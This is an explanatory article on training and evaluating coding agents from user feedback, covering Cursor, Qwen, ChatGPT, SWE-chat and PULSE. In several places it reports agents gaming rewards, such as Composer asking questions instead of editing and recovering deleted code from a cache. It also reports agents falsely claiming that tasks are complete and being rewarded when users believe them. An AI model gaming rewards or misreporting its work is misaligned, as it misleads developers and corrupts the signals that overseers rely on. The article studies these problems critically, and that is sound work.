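The trace may also belong to a new task. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's article about Cursor's evaluations, describes a CursorBench task that consists of a stack trace and the word "fix". Cursor's judge therefore has to decide whether the work the agent just did caused the error.

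Users have to notice an error to complain about it, but they can move on without checking anything. Labels built from their follow-up messages will therefore tend to be more reliable for failures than for successes.

Naman Jain writes that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several such measures instead of optimizing a single one. This makes it harder for an agent to improve its score through a quirk of one measure. For example, if an agent asked more questions, more of its edits might persist, but it would probably also annoy developers and get more dissatisfied messages. The approach protects less against false reports, which can improve several measures at once.

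### An open version in which waiting means rejection

The team behind RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, built its own version of Cursor's Tab training. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report what users do with each suggestion. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if she makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

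Here inaction counts as failure, whereas in Intercom's billing it counts as success. The difference makes some sense because a support customer can use an answer without pressing anything, while an autocomplete suggestion does nothing until the user accepts it. Ignoring a suggestion therefore usually means the user didn't want it.

The 10-second limit still produces wrong labels. If a developer spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the plugin has already recorded a rejection. It also records a rejection when a developer reads the suggestion, sees how to solve her problem and types a slightly different version. Training on these labels would favor short code that looks right at a glance over code that takes time to check.

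RLinf doesn't provide evidence about how much this matters, because the team lacked enough real users and instead had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test samples, beating the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. These results show that the training could raise the judge's scores, but not that developers would accept more suggestions or that the accepted code would work.

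An agent that edits files directly fits neither default well. Its changes take effect without a keypress, so a user's inaction doesn't show that she rejected them or that she checked them.

### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a mistake, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't happen. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a kind of bug report. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model.

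Real work removes some opportunities to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which Cursor deletes a feature from a codebase and asks the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checker cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code for the model to recover.

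But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the two hacks in the same post show how that can fail. Developers could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, but their irritation didn't automatically correct the reward. Cursor's staff found the problem by watching the editing rate.

Cursor's argument is weaker still for failures that users can't see. A developer who believes a false claim from the agent has no reason to object, so Cursor gets no bug report. A developer who discovers the failure later may object too late for the objection to be used in training.

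Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the developer accepts the import fix at 3 p.m. and the job fails eleven hours later, Cursor could have completed two training cycles by then, and the first may have rewarded the bad fix.

Waiting longer would make the data stale, because a failure that Cursor discovers after two updates comes from an older version of the model, and the method needs fresh data. Real-time RL therefore favors quick labels, even though many software failures take days or weeks to appear. Cursor can still use slow evidence, such as the keep rate after a long interval, to compare versions in A/B tests, and it can turn late failures into new test cases if someone traces them back to the agent.

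None of this shows that real-time RL has made Composer less honest. Comparing how often its completion messages are false before and after such training would settle the question, but Cursor hasn't published those figures.

### Less frequent feedback on longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often. Cursor would then get fewer reactions, but they expect each one to be clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

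That is plausible when the result is easy to check. A developer who asks for a working login page can try to log in. But a finished project contains more code than a single edit, and she may read less of it. If the agent rewrites the whole import system and reports that it works for all suppliers, she might test two of them and accept the rest, giving a clear verdict based on little checking.

A single verdict also makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an agent's attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

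Cursor's training system inserts a short hint where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This method can correct a bad tool call or a confusing explanation, but someone or something first has to identify the mistake, which a silent user doesn't do.

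In that post, Cursor emphasizes simulated training and doesn't mention real-time RL. Cursor says it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In July, SpaceX's AI company released Grok 4.5, a coding model trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is unclear how much the newer models learn from live reactions.

The longer tasks have since arrived. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent can keep track of months of work and delegate parts of it to thousands of other agents. The user may never see most of the individual changes, so her reaction to the finished project would have to serve as the label for all of them.

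## Qwen and ChatGPT: reading a verdict in the user's next message

A user who writes back gives a company more evidence than one who leaves, but her message may not show whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the agent has repaired the supplier import, and the developer's next message is "make it handle empty files too". She may be complaining because the import crashed on an empty file. She may be happy with the repair and want an extra feature. Or she may have originally asked for empty files to stop the import and then changed her mind.

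Cursor uses a language model to read such replies when testing its agent. Alibaba's Qwen Team also trains its models on these replies. Its paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), includes the instructions it gives the language model that judges them.

### How Qwen's judge labels a reply

The conversations come from senior software engineers at the company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team first removes the assistant's reasoning and most of the output from its tools. A Qwen model then reads each conversation and treats every user message after the first as a reaction to the assistant's previous response. For each message it records:

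- **Polarity:** whether the user expressed approval (positive), dissatisfaction (negative) or neither (neutral).
- **Confidence:** high, medium or low.
- **Signal type:** whether the evidence is explicit wording, behavior such as restating the request, or a pattern across several messages, such as ever shorter replies.
- **Reason for dissatisfaction:** an execution error, a misunderstanding, an omission, unrequested work, inefficiency or poor communication.
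- **Fairness:** whether the user's verdict matches what the assistant actually did.

The judge also quotes the words that support each label and gives the whole conversation an outcome. It labels a message negative if it mixes praise and criticism, and should lean toward neutral if the message is ambiguous.

Under these rules, "make it handle empty files too" would probably get the following labels:

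| What happened before | What she means | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| She had asked for empty files to work, and the agent ignored this | Complaint | Negative, omission |
| She hadn't mentioned them, and last night's import crashed on one | Complaint | Neutral |
| The import works, and a new supplier sends empty files | Extension | Neutral |
| She had asked for empty files to stop the import | Change of mind | Neutral |

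The second label is wrong, but the judge can't detect this because the crash isn't in the conversation. If she had pasted the error message, the label would have been negative, because under the instructions an error the user hits while running the assistant's code counts as the assistant's fault unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

Small differences in wording can change the label. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" is labeled positive because the user builds on the assistant's work. "Add a 'remember me' feature" is labeled neutral because nothing shows that the user looked at the earlier work. Qwen is more cautious here than Cursor, which treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

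### Mostly neutral replies

The dataset contains 125,528 conversations with 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding opening messages, the judge labeled 76.6% of user messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Negative messages were almost six times as common as positive ones, which the team attributes to people usually moving straight to the next request when something works but speaking up when it doesn't.

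Execution errors account for 56.6% of the complaints, and misunderstandings account for 21.1%. The judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but in only 18.7% of its neutral labels, which are the largest group.

*The Verification Horizon* doesn't report how often this judge agrees with humans, although it does for another judge, which checks the quality of test tasks. As evidence that the reply labels are reliable, the team points out that 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge assigns both kinds of label in a single pass. If it misread a user's messages as complaints, it would probably also mark the conversation as a failure, and the two labels would still agree.

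### How the labels enter training

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate all the assistant's responses equally. A second method also imitates the responses, but weights each one 1.2 if the user's reply was positive, 1.0 if it was neutral and 0.8 if it was negative.

Reweighting was unreliable. With equal weights, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 41.8%. Giving rejected responses a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and dropping those responses lowered it to 37.2%. Discarding whole conversations that the judge had marked as failed or abandoned didn't help much either. So a company can't assume that filtering out sessions with negative labels will improve its agent.

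The third method, Span-KTO, actively pushes the model away from responses that users rejected. For a response S in a conversation x, the training system computes

r(S) = log [π_θ(S | x) / π_ref(S | x)].

Here, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The value r(S) rises when training has made the response more likely. The system compares it with z, a running average over recent responses, and calculates a loss, which training tries to reduce:

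- after a positive reply: −σ(β(r − z))
- after a negative reply: −σ(−β(r − z))

As before, σ is an S-shaped function, and β controls the strength of the effect. Reducing the loss makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, training affects a response less once it has moved far enough from the average.

Each response gets a single label. If a user writes that the formatting is fine but the sorting is wrong, training pushes against both.

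The model still imitates responses that drew a neutral reply. If the developer believes a false completion report and asks for an export page next, the judge will probably label her message neutral, and the model will then learn to write the same false report.

### The benchmark results

Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, the company's private software engineering benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

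The SWE-bench gains are stronger evidence than a drop in complaints would be, because they are measured by running tests on the repaired code, not by whether users are satisfied. The gains suggest that developers' replies contain information about what makes code work.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The team used SWE-bench scores to choose its settings and the best saved versions of its model, which may inflate the results on those tests. Even so, the average was between 43.8% and 47.8% for all three values of β, above the 41.8% for plain imitation. The tuning results don't include Aone-bench, but outsiders can't inspect that benchmark. Span-KTO differs from imitation in both its training method and its use of labels. A run with shuffled labels would show how much the labels contributed, but the paper doesn't report one.

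None of the benchmarks measures how often the agent falsely claims success. The closest evidence comes from a language model that scored the agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories of behavior. The execution error category covers misleading claims of completion, failing to verify work and ignoring evidence. On tasks the models didn't solve, Span-KTO scored 13.9% higher in this category than plain imitation. Training on complaints may therefore have made the model somewhat more honest, but the combined score doesn't show which of these behaviors improved.

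### What the fairness label concedes

The Qwen Team assesses a training signal partly by its faithfulness (how much of the user's real intent it captures) and its robustness (whether it stays accurate as the agent gets better at exploiting it). The team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and considers their judgments relatively robust because those judgments depend on whether the work is useful. It decided against training a reward model on users' replies because a stronger agent would learn to exploit the gaps between that model and what users want.

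But a language model still decides what each user meant, so the signal is only as accurate as that interpretation. The robustness claim is also largely untested, because the conversations were collected before training began and the agent couldn't influence its own labels. The team hopes to create a "data flywheel" in which conversations with each version help train the next. An agent that learned to write more convincing reports could then influence the user replies it was trained on.

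The judge's instructions cover cases where the user is wrong. In one example, the assistant writes a recursive function (one that calls itself) with no condition to make it stop. The user looks only at the function's first line and writes, "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." The correct label is positive but unreasonable, and the instructions call this a "dangerous sample" that must not be used as a positive example.

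According to the paper, 98.9% of user evaluations were reasonable. But this judge, like those in customer service, can catch only mistakes that are visible in the conversation. It could catch the missing stop condition but would probably miss the import that leaves 2% of products at their old prices, so we can learn little from the figure about how often users were misled.

The training formulas also leave out the fairness label and use only polarity. According to the paper, developers can filter out unfair complaints, which make up about 0.8% of negative labels, or give them less weight.

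### ChatGPT's good and bad interactions

The same approach can track satisfaction across a whole product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a GPT-5 classifier to label each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown, based on any satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

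This is the reverse of Qwen's result, where complaints far outnumbered approval. The products and tasks differ, and even within ChatGPT the ratio of Good to Bad was 2.7 for technical help but more than 7 for self-expression, such as personal reflection and role play. The labeling rules may differ too. Qwen's judge doesn't count "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" as approval, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier would, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its prompt.

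Chatterji and colleagues tested the classifier on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its agreement score with the majority of three human annotators was 0.14, barely above chance. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more (0.20). They saw the user's messages but not the assistant's response, which would have made it harder to tell a complaint from a new request. The researchers kept the classifier, arguing that the low scores mainly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text.

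They also compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings. The next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled Good as Bad after a thumbs-up, but about equally likely to get either label after a thumbs-down. Either the classifier missed many dissatisfied users, or those users were no longer dissatisfied by their next message.

Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings. If Unknown is equally common after both kinds of rating, 100 rated interactions labeled Good or Bad would include about 7 Bad labels after a thumbs-down and 8 after a thumbs-up. More than half of the Bad labels would then follow a response the user had rated positively. Some of these users may have liked the answer and then asked for a correction.

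The comparison includes only users who rated a response and wrote another message. The classifier also reads the next message only "if one exists", so a user who leaves adds nothing to either the Good or the Bad count. This can distort the trend. Suppose 300 users express satisfaction and 100 complain, a ratio of three to one. If 25 of the 100 start leaving instead of complaining, the ratio rises to four to one, even though nobody is happier.

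### When complaints help training

Users also explain what they wanted when they complain, and Liu and colleagues tested whether these explanations help train other models. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where many people come to compare chatbots. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite responses that had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they added the first response and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewritten responses.

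They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers to both, and higher is better:

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
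| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any training.

The ambiguity of follow-up messages may be part of the problem. The small models learned to answer the original request as if they already knew the follow-up. This teaches a useful habit when a follow-up such as "make it handle empty files too" corrects an omission, but if it extends the request, the model learns to add features nobody requested. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests are detailed and clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes can make it follow clear instructions less closely. They also suggest that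 the method may help more with easy tasks than with hard ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is at fault. They used four methods to insert errors into 500 good answers to difficult questions, then asked models to improve the results. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, improved from 42.7% to 77.9%.

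When a stronger Gemini model compared the original and corrected answers in cases that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, it chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. Judges did worse on problems that a model couldn't fix unaided, and they often favored changes in style. In real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer even less often, but humans agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on which answers were correct.

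This kind of bias could explain some of the WildBench losses, since those questions are harder to judge. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. They showed that a model can fix an answer when given feedback on it, which is easier than learning a general lesson from the feedback.

They also found that much feedback doesn't generalize. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference, so a model shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan. Coding complaints may be more useful because code that crashes for one developer often crashes for others. That could help explain why Qwen's labels improved its results, although the two studies also trained their models in very different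 ways.

### Learning from a reply without a verdict

A company can also train on replies without first sorting them into praise and complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model was to write each token of its response before and after it sees the user's next message. The training signal for token yᵢ is

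Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)],

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y₍<i₎ is the earlier part of the response. If the message makes a token less likely, training discourages it. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and objects. The objection makes the extra words less likely, while the "yes" can remain. This is more precise than Span-KTO, which gives the whole response a single label.

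The researchers trained chat models, not agents, on about 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all the main benchmarks, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model also followed instructions better, but its score on difficult math and coding questions dropped from 9.0% to 7.8%. When trained on unselected conversations, the larger model made smaller gains and did slightly worse on the difficult questions.

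Messages on unrelated topics produced almost no training signal, and occasionally a slightly positive one. The model would therefore learn little when a developer is misled by a false report and moves on, whereas Span-KTO would train it to imitate the report.

However, the method doesn't show whether a follow-up is a complaint or a new request. "Make it handle empty files too" would probably make code with an empty-file check more likely in either case. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users may reward evasive or misleading responses, and that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

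### The last response has no reply

None of these methods can judge the last response in a conversation, because the user doesn't reply to it. If each of Qwen's 125,528 conversations ends with a response from the assistant, about 23% of the 535,737 responses have no reply. The share is higher in short conversations, and half of Qwen's conversations ended within three rounds.

Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume that the conversation continues, so their method excludes conversations with only one response. They started with about 20,000 conversations and left out roughly 6,000 because the user never wrote back. Some of those users may have had their task solved, while others may have given up or been misled.

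Qwen's judge assigns an outcome to whole conversations, and it marked only 1.0% as abandoned. In both examples of abandonment that the paper lists, users announce that they are giving up, and one writes, "I'll do it myself". A developer who makes the same decision but silently closes the window gives the judge much less evidence. However, if a user rejects a response and the assistant revises it, the judge doesn't count the revision as accepted when the conversation ends before the user reacts.

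An agent's last response is often its completion message, so the missing reply matters most when a company wants to detect false reports. In the worked example, false reports left 210 of 300 failed tasks without a complaint, and a company that trained only on replies would have no negative label for those 210. Unlike a company that counts silence as success, it wouldn't reward those endings directly, but it would still penalize false reports less often than honest ones.

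One possible remedy is to predict the missing verdict. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models trained on real conversations to imitate both what users write and how they privately evaluate the assistant. These models' ratings matched human judgments more closely than those of models only prompted to act like users. Such a simulator could rate the last response in a conversation and might identify some of the users who gave up. But if the developer closed the window believing the import worked, an accurate simulator would predict that she was satisfied.

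## SWE-chat: what recorded coding sessions show

Outsiders can't check most of the labels that Cursor, Alibaba and OpenAI use, because the companies keep the conversations private. *SWE-chat*, a public dataset from Stanford University, contains complete coding sessions and the code that developers saved afterwards.

The first version of *SWE-chat*, released in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions. The figures below come from the second version (September 2026), which has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from more than 700 public projects. Developers opt in by installing a logging tool from the company Entire. They are mostly early adopters working on open-source software, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

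Entire's tool links each session to a commit, which is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. It also records whether the human or the agent wrote each committed line.

### How the team measured success, pushback and survival

SWE-chat measures success by having a language model read each conversation, along with a summary of the agent's tool calls and commits, and score it from 0 to 100. The model is instructed to weigh the ending heavily. The score goes up if the user signs off or moves on to a new topic, and down if the user leaves silently after an unresolved error. The model can therefore distinguish silent endings that follow an unresolved error from other silent endings, but only if the error appears in the conversation.

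To measure pushback, SWE-chat used a smaller model that read each user message and everything before it, then labeled the message a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. The definition of a correction is broad enough to include "On second thought, skip the tests," even though the agent did nothing wrong. SWE-chat took interruptions directly from the logs.

To measure how much of the agent's code survived, the team replayed its edits in order, tagged every line it wrote and checked which lines reached the commit. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines and replaces 10 of them itself, and the developer then deletes 30. The remaining 60 lines are 60% of everything the agent wrote and 67% of what it handed over. In the real data, the figures are 59.4% of everything written and 65.4% of what was handed over. Developers chose not to commit most of the lost code. When the team checked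 100 such deletions by hand, 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

Cursor's keep rate checks the code again after a fixed time, but this measure stops at the commit, so a failure the developer discovers the next morning doesn't lower it.

The 59.4% figure was 44.3% in the April release. Between the two releases, the number of projects more than tripled and the share of sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved.

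### How well humans and models agreed

Two annotators independently labeled 90 messages for pushback, using four labels. They chose the same label for 88.9% of the messages, with an agreement score of 0.83, and agreed on whether a message was pushback at all for 94.4%. So people can recognize pushback fairly reliably when they see the whole conversation.

The model that labeled the full dataset did worse. On 100 examples with labels the annotators had settled on, it chose the right one of the four categories 67% of the time and correctly judged whether there was any pushback 79% of the time. A larger model reached 83% on the pushback question, but the team considered it too expensive.

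The judge's 21% error rate means the true pushback rate could be well above or below the headline 45.7%. If the judge errs equally often on pushback and on other messages, the correction from the worked example gives (0.457 − 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.21), or about 43%. The true rate would be about 25% if all the errors were false alarms, and about 67% if they were all missed complaints.

The annotators found it harder to agree on success. They ranked sessions in a similar order (a correlation of 0.76), but agreement between their actual scores was lower, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.60 on the same scale. The averages were closer, with the annotators averaging 78.3 on their 100 sessions and the judge 73.2 across the dataset. A score for a single session is therefore much less reliable than an average over many, which matters to a company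 that wants to train on individual sessions. The Stanford team advises against taking any of these model-generated labels at face value.

### Why sessions score well despite constant pushback

The judge gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more. But in the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

Part of the explanation is that 50 is a low threshold. Under the scoring rules, a score of 50 to 69 means the agent made meaningful progress but left a significant part of the work incomplete or left a known defect, so the 87.5% is not the share of sessions in which the agent solved the problem.

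The figures also measure different units, since pushback is counted per message and success is scored per session, which contains about 13 user messages on average. Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix her import and then writes "it's still crashing", "use the supplier's date format, don't guess" and "good, now add a test". Two of her three follow-ups are pushback, but if the import works at the end, the session can still earn a high score.

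Much of this pushback is ordinary steering. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise corrections.

Pushback also depends on the kind of work. It reached 74% for messages about the visible parts of websites and apps, one of the two highest rates among the study's 20 topics. This may be because a misplaced button is easier to notice than a mistake in a database job, which can stay hidden for weeks. If so, a low pushback rate on the import could simply mean that its errors are harder to notice.

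A company that treated every pushback as a failed turn would conclude that the agent fails almost half the time, whereas looking only at how sessions end would suggest that it usually succeeds. The number of corrections is better evidence of how much effort the user had to put in than of whether they got what they wanted.

The timing of an interruption also seems to matter. The team read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that the most common problems were work unrelated to the request and interruptions that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful. The judge penalizes abrupt endings, which accounts for some of this pattern.

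In some of the pushback, users correct false claims that the work is done. In one example, the agent says it has fixed a feature, and the user replies with a screenshot showing it still broken. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Like Qwen's judge, Transluce's judges read only transcripts, so they probably miss failures that show up later.

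### Sessions that never reach the dataset

Entire's tool saves a session's log along with a commit. If a developer throws away everything the agent did and commits nothing, the log never reaches the public project, so the dataset tends to miss sessions in which users gave up completely.

The Stanford team calculated how much the mean score could fall if it included abandoned sessions that the tool didn't capture. If those sessions are a share *a* of all sessions and each scores zero, the true mean is 73.2 × (1 − *a*). The table adds two columns to the team's calculation, one for the number of missing sessions, assuming 18,000 were captured, and one for the share of sessions that would score 50 or more.

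| Share of all sessions missing | Missing sessions | Mean score | Score of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.2 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 65.9 | 78.8% |
| 20% | 4,500 | 58.6 | 70.0% |
| 30% | about 7,700 | 51.2 | 61.3% |

These shares are assumptions, and the real share is unknown. Scoring every missing session zero is also harsh. The agent might explain that the import fails because of a database permission, and the developer might then fix the permission herself without changing any code. That session would be missing too, even though it was a good abandonment. If 20% of sessions were missing and they deserved an average of 30, the overall mean would be 64.6, instead of the 58.6 we get by scoring them zero.

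Missing sessions can also distort a comparison between two versions of an agent. If more of the dissatisfied users leave without a recorded session, the average across recorded sessions rises, as with ChatGPT's ratio of good to bad interactions.

A company that runs its own agent can log every session, so it doesn't have to lose these. But it has the same problem whenever its label depends on something the user does later, such as committing code, replying or giving a rating.

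### When more code survives and more of it is unsafe

SWE-chat defines vibe coding sessions as those in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. They make up 41.1% of the dataset. In collaborative sessions, the human and the agent both contributed. In human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of the committed code, though it may have given advice.

To check security, the team ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, before and after each commit.

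| Type of session | Agent's code that reaches the commit | New security findings per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | None | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe coding scores higher than collaborative coding on survival, but it introduces about 3.8 times as many security findings per line as human-only coding and 3.2 times as many as collaborative coding. All of these findings are in code that developers committed, so a survival metric counts the flawed lines as successes when the agent wrote them.

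SWE-chat warns that the higher survival rate is hard to interpret. The agent's code may fit the request better in these sessions, or users may examine it less. To illustrate the second explanation with invented numbers, suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, 300 of them flawed. A careful developer deletes 250 flawed lines and 100 good ones, so 65% of the code survives and 8% of the surviving lines are flawed. A developer in a hurry deletes 100 flawed lines and 50 good ones, so 85% survives and 24% of the surviving lines are flawed.

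Users who vibe code push back about as often as everyone else, but they can complain about what a program does without reading its code. Semgrep found flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. A page with this flaw can look normal to the developer who tests it.

The security comparison also has limits. Semgrep's findings are warnings, and a third of them come from a single rule about automated workflows. Developers chose when to vibe code, so the projects may differ in ways that affect security. Even vibe coding produced only about one finding per 2,100 lines, and that rate is little evidence of whether the rest of the surviving code works.

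Survival also doesn't measure what the code cost to produce. The median vibe-coding session cost $2.71 in computing per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for the median collaboration session.

### PULSE: filling in missing ratings

Few users rate an agent, so Chen and colleagues developed PULSE, a method that trains a model to predict the missing ratings and then uses the real ones to correct the predictions. They tested it on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Only 1,747 sessions had a rating, and the average was 4.07 out of 5 stars.

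The model predicts a rating from 15 features of a session, including the user's tone, the number of messages, signs of failure and whether the agent uploaded code to the shared project. For each version of the agent, the estimated satisfaction is

mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions),

where λ is larger when the predictions track the ratings more closely. Suppose users give a version 4.0 stars on average, and the model predicts 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 3.9. The model's general optimism or pessimism cancels out, because it affects both predictions.

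PULSE uses new ratings for each version, so it avoids the outdated correction in the worked example. But it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found that users sent noticeably more messages in rated sessions, though the other differences were small. The method also estimates satisfaction rather than success.

The best model's predictions correlated only weakly with real ratings, at 0.29, and language models that read the full session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. The real ratings correlated at only about 0.1 with whether the agent committed or uploaded code.

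Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that PULSE narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 39.5% compared with an ordinary A/B test. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29. With about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the standard formula for this kind of estimate gives a reduction of only about 4% at that correlation, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. The discrepancy could arise if the model had already trained on some of the ratings in these tests, which would make its predictions look too accurate.

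#### Ratings and benchmarks

In the A/B tests, satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of user task. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. The widest gap was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 did 19% better on the benchmark and 17.9% worse in the ratings. Some of these comparisons use as few as 35 ratings, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

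The paper also reports a negative correlation between the benchmark differences and the rating differences for these two models, giving it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. The seven pairs of numbers it lists produce a correlation of about +0.3, which turns negative if one pair is removed. Seven pairs are too few to support a conclusion either way, so it is safer to conclude only that a better benchmark score didn't guarantee happier users.

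#### What fewer messages mean

In rated sessions, users sent 32% fewer messages to GPT-5 than to Claude, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up earlier. The lower ratings and a 16% drop in code uploads support this interpretation. But as with Bing's queries per session, fewer messages could also mean that users needed fewer attempts. When Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending more and more messages as they tried to recover from repeated failures. In the test of visible plans, however, they interpreted additional messages as a sign of engagement.

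### Do corrections track correctness?

Neither SWE-chat nor PULSE independently tested whether the agent's work was correct. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with an assessment of the finished code. They turned 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into tasks that new agents could attempt. A language model played the original user, either sending a message or staying silent after each of the agent's turns.

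Another model inspected the final code and scored it against a fixed list of weighted goals. An attempt passed if the goals it met made up at least 85% of the total weight. The researchers also counted corrections, scoring each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2.

Across seven models, those that passed more often tended to need fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time with 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% of the time with 2.17. The pattern was weaker among models with middling pass rates. GLM-5.1 passed less often than GPT-5.5 (52% against 58%) but needed slightly fewer corrections (1.54 against 1.59).

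So the number of corrections does reflect correctness when averaged over many tasks, at least with simulated users. This doesn't show that an individual session without corrections succeeded. The simulated user also knows what the original user wanted and receives a summary of the agent's activity and code changes after every turn, which are advantages a real user may lack. A real user might read only the completion message, so false reports could lower the number of corrections, as in the worked example.

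The simulated user also sometimes stays silent for the wrong reason. *SWE-WhatIf* tested several user simulators on recorded sessions, and in 96.1% of the runs with the one from *SWE-Together*, at least one reply let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in. When an agent departed from the recorded path, no prepared message fit, so the simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on.

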